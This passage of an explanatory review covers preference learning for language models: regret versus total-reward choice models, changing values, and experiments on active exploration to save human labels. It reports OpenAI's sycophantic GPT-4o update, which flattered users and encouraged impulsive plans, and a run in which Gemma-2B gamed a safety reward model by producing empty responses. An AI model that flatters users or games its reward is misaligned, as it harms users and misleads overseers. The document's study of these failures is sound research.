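In one example, Knox and colleagues compare two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car avoids an imminent crash but gets scraped, which has a small negative reward. The total-reward model ranks the first clip higher, while the shortfall model ranks the second higher, as most viewers probably would.

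To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a grid, including the reward for each event, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 people, each between two short paths. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for shortfall, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models therefore typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 54% and 57%, a modest improvement over the 50% from guessing. Reward functions learned with the shortfall model also led to near-optimal play more often when there were few comparisons, though both models did well with larger datasets.

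The shortfall model has a theoretical advantage in tasks that can end early. If every step toward a goal has a reward of −1, the best policy reaches the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes the best policy avoid the goal forever, but it doesn't change the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length. The total-reward model therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but the shortfall model can, because the best action always has a shortfall of 0.

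*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyzes the case where people judge by shortfall but the learner treats their choices as evidence of reward. The mistake would be harmless if the learner knew every shortfall exactly, because the policy with the smallest expected total shortfall also has the highest expected reward. But a learner that uses the total-reward model on segments of equal length may add an arbitrary constant to every step, which can make it avoid the goal.

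Later experiments make it harder to say that people naturally follow either model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants the total reward of each path and others its shortfall. Both groups' choices moved toward the model that matched the displayed number, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a similar effect. When participants then moved to a new game, training in total reward still influenced their choices, but training in shortfall did not, possibly because the harder calculation had tired them. Although training in total reward brought choices closer to that model, the reward functions learned with it performed comparatively poorly.

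The shortfall model also assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when they lack expertise.

For a single response to a single prompt, the two models predict the same choices. In the wine-stain example, this is because A is 2 units better than C in both reward and shortfall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore consider the distinction mostly irrelevant to current training of language models, but expect it to matter for longer tasks.

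Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the shortfall model to train a policy directly, with much the same algebra as DPO. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes RePO, which applies the idea to the steps of a language model's reasoning. RePO scores a step by DPO's implicit reward minus a penalty for how far the policy that wrote the rest of the text departs from the best policy. The penalty reflects the idea that people judge a step partly by where they expect it to lead. Kim and colleagues note in a footnote that their "regret" differs from the standard one.

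RePO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 to 55.1%, compared with 32.9% for DPO. KTO, a method based on the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, reached 52.3% and beat RePO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. RePO also beat DPO on most of the mathematics tests, but for those tests Kim and colleagues tuned the settings only for RePO and its variant, which used a learning rate ten times that of the other methods.

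These results show that RePO can be a useful training method, but they provide little evidence about how people judge, because GPT-5-mini scored the chat responses used for training and a program checked the mathematical answers against known solutions.

### Values that change

Most of the regret bounds so far assume that people's values stay the same. If values drift, old comparisons become outdated and the learner has to discard them. Suppose the difference in reward between two closely matched responses rises steadily by 1 unit every 10,000 comparisons. An estimate from the last 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.2, while one from the last 10,000 has a standard error of 0.02 but lags behind the current difference by 0.5. The best window is about 930 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.08. Collecting feedback for longer doesn't reduce this error, so regret can keep growing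 in proportion to T.

Regret is harder to define if the responses change what people want. Suppose users who see long answers every day come to like them more. The learner has little regret by their new values, partly because it created them, but may have a lot by their old ones. A fair comparison would also have to consider what users would have wanted if they had seen another policy's answers. Users' values are then part of the state, so the problem is no longer a contextual bandit.

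People may also change their answers because they know a system will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach a model the norms they wanted it to follow.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favor more agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

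Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company released it because its standard evaluations looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Such a trial measures users' immediate reactions, much as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do, so it can easily miss a bias that both share. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the update changed what users wanted or only appealed to a taste for agreement that they already had.

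## How much human feedback does exploration save on language models?

In the most favorable experiment so far, learning online and choosing informative comparisons together cut the labels a language model needed by more than a factor of ten. Other experiments showed smaller savings or none, depending on how the learner picked its comparisons and how it trained on them. Nearly all of these experiments used another model in place of human judges, so the saving with real people is still uncertain.

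### Google DeepMind's experiment

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a 9-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma family that had gone through supervised training but not RLHF. The learner worked through 200,000 training prompts, on topics such as writing, coding and science, in batches of 64. For each prompt, it sent two responses to a simulator, which picked one. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each response a reward, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference into a probability of choosing each response, and picked one at random according to those probabilities.

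They measured progress by win rate, which is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the original model's. For this they used 1,000 prompts that played no part in training or tuning. They compared four methods:

| Method | Pair shown to the simulator | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two responses from the original policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
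| Periodic | Two responses from the latest policy | Retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two of sixteen responses from the current policy, picked at random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of sixteen responses whose comparison is most uncertain | After every 64 labels |

All four methods use a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a separate reward model, but the best version of this approach performed much worse than the online method.

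### Choosing the most informative pair

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and the exploring method needs a measure of uncertainty for each pair. Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model's main network. Each head gives its own reward estimate, and together the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

Each head sums the outputs of two networks with random initial weights. One network stays fixed, and the other learns from the simulator's choices. The second network learns to correct for the first on responses like those the simulator has already judged, so the heads' outputs become similar there. Their outputs still differ on unfamiliar responses, where training has not yet corrected the random differences.

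For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first response wins. The learner shows the pair whose 100 predictions have the largest variance. If half the heads put response A one unit of reward above B and the other half put it one unit below, the predictions are 73% and 27%, and their variance is 0.053. If half the heads instead put A 9 units above a terrible response and the other half put it 11 units above, the heads still differ by 2 units, but both predictions exceed 99.98% and the variance is about 19 million times smaller. The rule therefore avoids the lopsided comparisons that make learning slow.

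Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." A human judgment is much more useful for the second pair.

A separate head gives the single reward estimate that trains the policy. After each batch of 64 choices, the method updates this estimate, the 100 heads and the policy.

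### Keeping the policy from collapsing

Let p be the reward model's estimate of the probability that response y beats y′. The policy update makes y more or less likely in proportion to

p − 1/2 + ε.

It also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's own recent weights. Each pair of responses counts in both orders. If the better response wins 73.1% of the time, its signal without ε is +0.231 and the worse response's is −0.231.

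Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improve for a while and then collapse. The small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, prevents this. If ε were 0.01, the two signals would become +0.241 and −0.221. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or learning more slowly, also helped but led to lower win rates.

They don't explain why the nudge works. One plausible reason is that making a bad response less likely doesn't determine what becomes more likely, and the replacement could be worse than either response. The nudge slightly favors raising the probability of text the policy already writes.

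### A measured tenfold and a projected thousandfold saving

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploring method matched the win rate of offline learning with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from online learning and from exploration as enormous, but they quantify only the combined gain. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the periodic and plain online methods helped but did not close the gap.

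The comparison between the two online methods mostly isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen, because both methods start from sixteen responses by the current policy. The exploring method also uses a larger network for its main reward estimate, but a larger network didn't improve the other methods. The improvement from offline to online learning is harder to interpret, because the online method also has the nudge and trains the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among sixteen, while the offline method trains it on random pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of the reward model rather than from fresher labels.

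The paper's larger claim, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b differ between methods. The win rate is 50% at n = a, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If two methods have different values of b, the ratio between the numbers of labels they need keeps growing. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method as for the offline one. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

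A thousandfold saving at a million labels means offline learning would need a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. If offline learning levels off below that, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless. Asghari and colleagues cite a study in which much more preference data brought insignificant gains with current RLHF techniques.

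### The 2024 version with a fixed language model

An earlier paper from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), found a tenfold saving in an experiment that better isolates the choice of pairs. The language model, the small model Gemini Nano, was never updated. The learner trained only a reward model and, at test time, used it to pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses. The competing methods received the same number of labels and also updated their reward models along the way.

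The best method was double Thompson sampling, which draws two of its ten reward heads at random and shows the response that each ranks highest. Passive sampling, which showed two ordinary responses from Gemini Nano, used 30,000 labels to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Only 2% of random pairs from 100 responses include the best one, so passive data contain few comparisons among the responses that matter at test time.

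A method that favored responses with high estimated rewards, without using uncertainty, performed much worse than double Thompson sampling. In one example, the simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but both methods at some point estimated the opposite. Double Thompson sampling was still uncertain enough to keep testing and corrected the mistake, while the other method ended up with the wrong preference.

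The 2024 experiment also included infomax, which picks the pair with the most variable predictions. Essentially the same rule succeeded in 2026, but in 2024 it did very well early on and later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor. In 2026, the sixteen candidates came from a policy that improved during training, so poor responses presumably became rarer, leaving fewer chances to waste labels on them.

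### Requesting labels for fewer prompts

A learner can also save labels by skipping prompts for which it can already predict the judgment. Ji and colleagues turned their theoretical algorithm into a version of DPO that requests a label only when the model is uncertain, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. They tested it by training zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model whose usual dataset has about 62,000 comparisons. Their method used about half as many labels as DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a set of public benchmarks. It saves labels on existing responses but doesn't find new ones.

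Liu and colleagues' method, SEA, combines predicted labels with active exploration. It uses Thompson sampling to pick responses and updates the policy continually. On a summarization task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed fewer labels than passive online learning, XPO, or the earlier active preference learning (APL) method.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tested SEA again and added a rule for choosing prompts. AERO generates twenty responses to each prompt and counts how many reward heads rank each response highest. If the heads disagree, a judge compares two of the responses. If they mostly agree, the reward model labels a pair whose result it can predict confidently. The reward model never trains on its own labels, because that could reinforce its mistakes.

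Singhal and colleagues measured the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. Each cell gives the final score and the number of labels from the judge:

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

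On the 8-billion-parameter model, SEA had reached 40.6% after 9,300 labels, and AERO reached the same score with 6,600. Online DPO needed about four times as many labels as SEA and about six times as many as AERO to reach 40.5%, although each figure comes from a single run. On the smallest model, the results for SEA and AERO are too close to tell which method is better.

AERO's choice of prompts matters, as a control experiment shows. When Singhal and colleagues sent the judge the same share of prompts at random, the average win rate was lower than with AERO at every number of labels they compared. They also tested COPO, which adds to DPO a bonus for rarely seen responses. It finished slightly below online DPO on the first two models and above it on the third, so this form of optimism didn't help consistently. But they had to adapt COPO to their setting, which may have affected its results.

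### When active selection doesn't help

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that two rules from the theory of dueling bandits can be worse than choosing at random. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, picked a pair, and had another large model judge it. They then used the resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

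| Rule for picking the pair | Language model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The last two rules are new and select pairs of responses that are likely to differ greatly in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response according to one draw of the reward function with the worst according to another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better language model than 60,000 random comparisons.

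This seems to contradict the theory, in which a lopsided comparison provides little information about rewards. But DPO trains directly on the pairs the judge compared. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often picked two strong answers, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from. For training the reward model, they consider differences below 0.02 too small to count, and by that standard infomax did about as well as random selection. When they replaced DPO with other training methods, random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better, but only with large datasets.

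The DeepMind method avoids this conflict. It uses uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trains the policy mostly on pairs with large differences in estimated reward. The pairs used to train the policy don't need human labels. This plausibly explains why infomax worked there but failed when combined with DPO.

The measure of uncertainty matters too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of APL, one of the methods that SEA had beaten. It has no reward heads and instead selects the prompts for which the policy's responses vary most, then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. When GPT-5-mini judged the harmlessness of responses from Qwen3-1.7B, random selection reached a win rate of 85% and APL reached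 66%.

APL also took about 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. In some runs with Gemma-2B, a weaker base model, APL did prevent the model from losing much of its general ability. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's responses are already varied enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

### How good is a simulated judge?

A simulator makes these comparisons practical because it can give each method hundreds of thousands of labels under identical conditions. It can also imitate individual human choices fairly well. The simulator of Dwaracherla and colleagues predicted about 75% of the human choices in two test sets, which is similar to the rate at which OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another.

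A reward model is much less reliable as a measure of whether a trained model has improved, because training can exploit its mistakes. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B was trained with a reward model designed to judge safety. Its responses got shorter until all 16 that they checked were empty, yet its win rate according to that reward model rose above 70%. The DeepMind experiment also used the same simulator for training and evaluation. Asghari and colleagues show one math problem that the exploring method solved and the offline method got wrong, so at least some of the difference is real. Singhal and colleagues have stronger evidence because AlpacaEval uses a separate judge, but that judge is also a language model.

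Human judgments could also make exploration less useful. In the DeepMind simulator, all randomness comes from independent draws around a common reward. Real raters have lasting differences in taste, and a pair may look informative only because of those differences. Another label on that pair would then provide more information about the rater than about which response is better. The judge in AERO's experiments was deterministic, and Singhal and colleagues leave tests with noisy or human feedback to future work.

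*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several ways of learning rewards for simulated control tasks from crowd-sourced human comparisons. None of the active methods did better than its own random version, and none predicted the human choices well. The main experiments had used an artificial judge that always preferred the trajectory with the higher total reward. Success with an artificial judge may therefore not carry over to people, although these results don't show that active selection fails when people judge text.

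### Which predictions of the theory hold up?

The experiments support the prediction that a fixed log limits learning and that responses from an improving policy help it. The evidence is strongest where a simulator provides both the labels and the test. The experiments also support AURORA's approach of requesting a label only when plausible reward functions differ on which response is best. AERO's reward heads are a rough substitute for that set of functions, and its control experiment shows that labels are more useful on prompts where the heads differ.

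The experiments don't test the stronger prediction that a learner should eventually need almost no labels if the best response has a clear lead. On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO requested labels for 52% of prompts in the first 100 batches and 45% in the third 100. It splits each batch into prompts with more and less disagreement, so it keeps requesting labels even if disagreement falls everywhere.

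The experiments also provide little evidence about very lopsided preferences. In the 2024 simulator, two labels of the same pair agreed about 62% of the time on average. That is the rate for a pair in which one response wins about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of only about 1.1. The exponential factors in the theory matter for much larger differences.

The DeepMind method has no regret proof. In the linear methods, the margin of error covers the true reward difference with a known probability. Disagreement between reward heads has no such guarantee, and since the heads share one main network, they can all make the same mistake. The proofs for greedy sampling don't apply either, because they assume a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, and the DeepMind method's reference point moves with the policy. For a different algorithm, *Towards Optimality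 in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, and it tests that algorithm on real preference datasets.

The method's exploration is also more limited than optimism in the theory, because the reward heads can only select from responses the policy has sampled. In the earlier example of the six-year-old who asks why the sky is blue, the policy wrote the best response 0.1% of the time, so sixteen samples would include it only 1.6% of the time. An optimistic learner would deliberately write it. The saving in labels comes from choosing well among responses that the policy already produces.

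Finally, these win rates don't measure regret, because they compare the learner with the original model instead of the best policy. As training succeeds, the original model becomes a weak opponent, so further gains in reward barely change the win rate. The win rate also leaves out the quality of the responses shown during learning, which would matter with live users. Asghari and colleagues' simulator gives every response a reward, so an experiment could record how far each displayed pair falls short of the best of the sixteen candidates.
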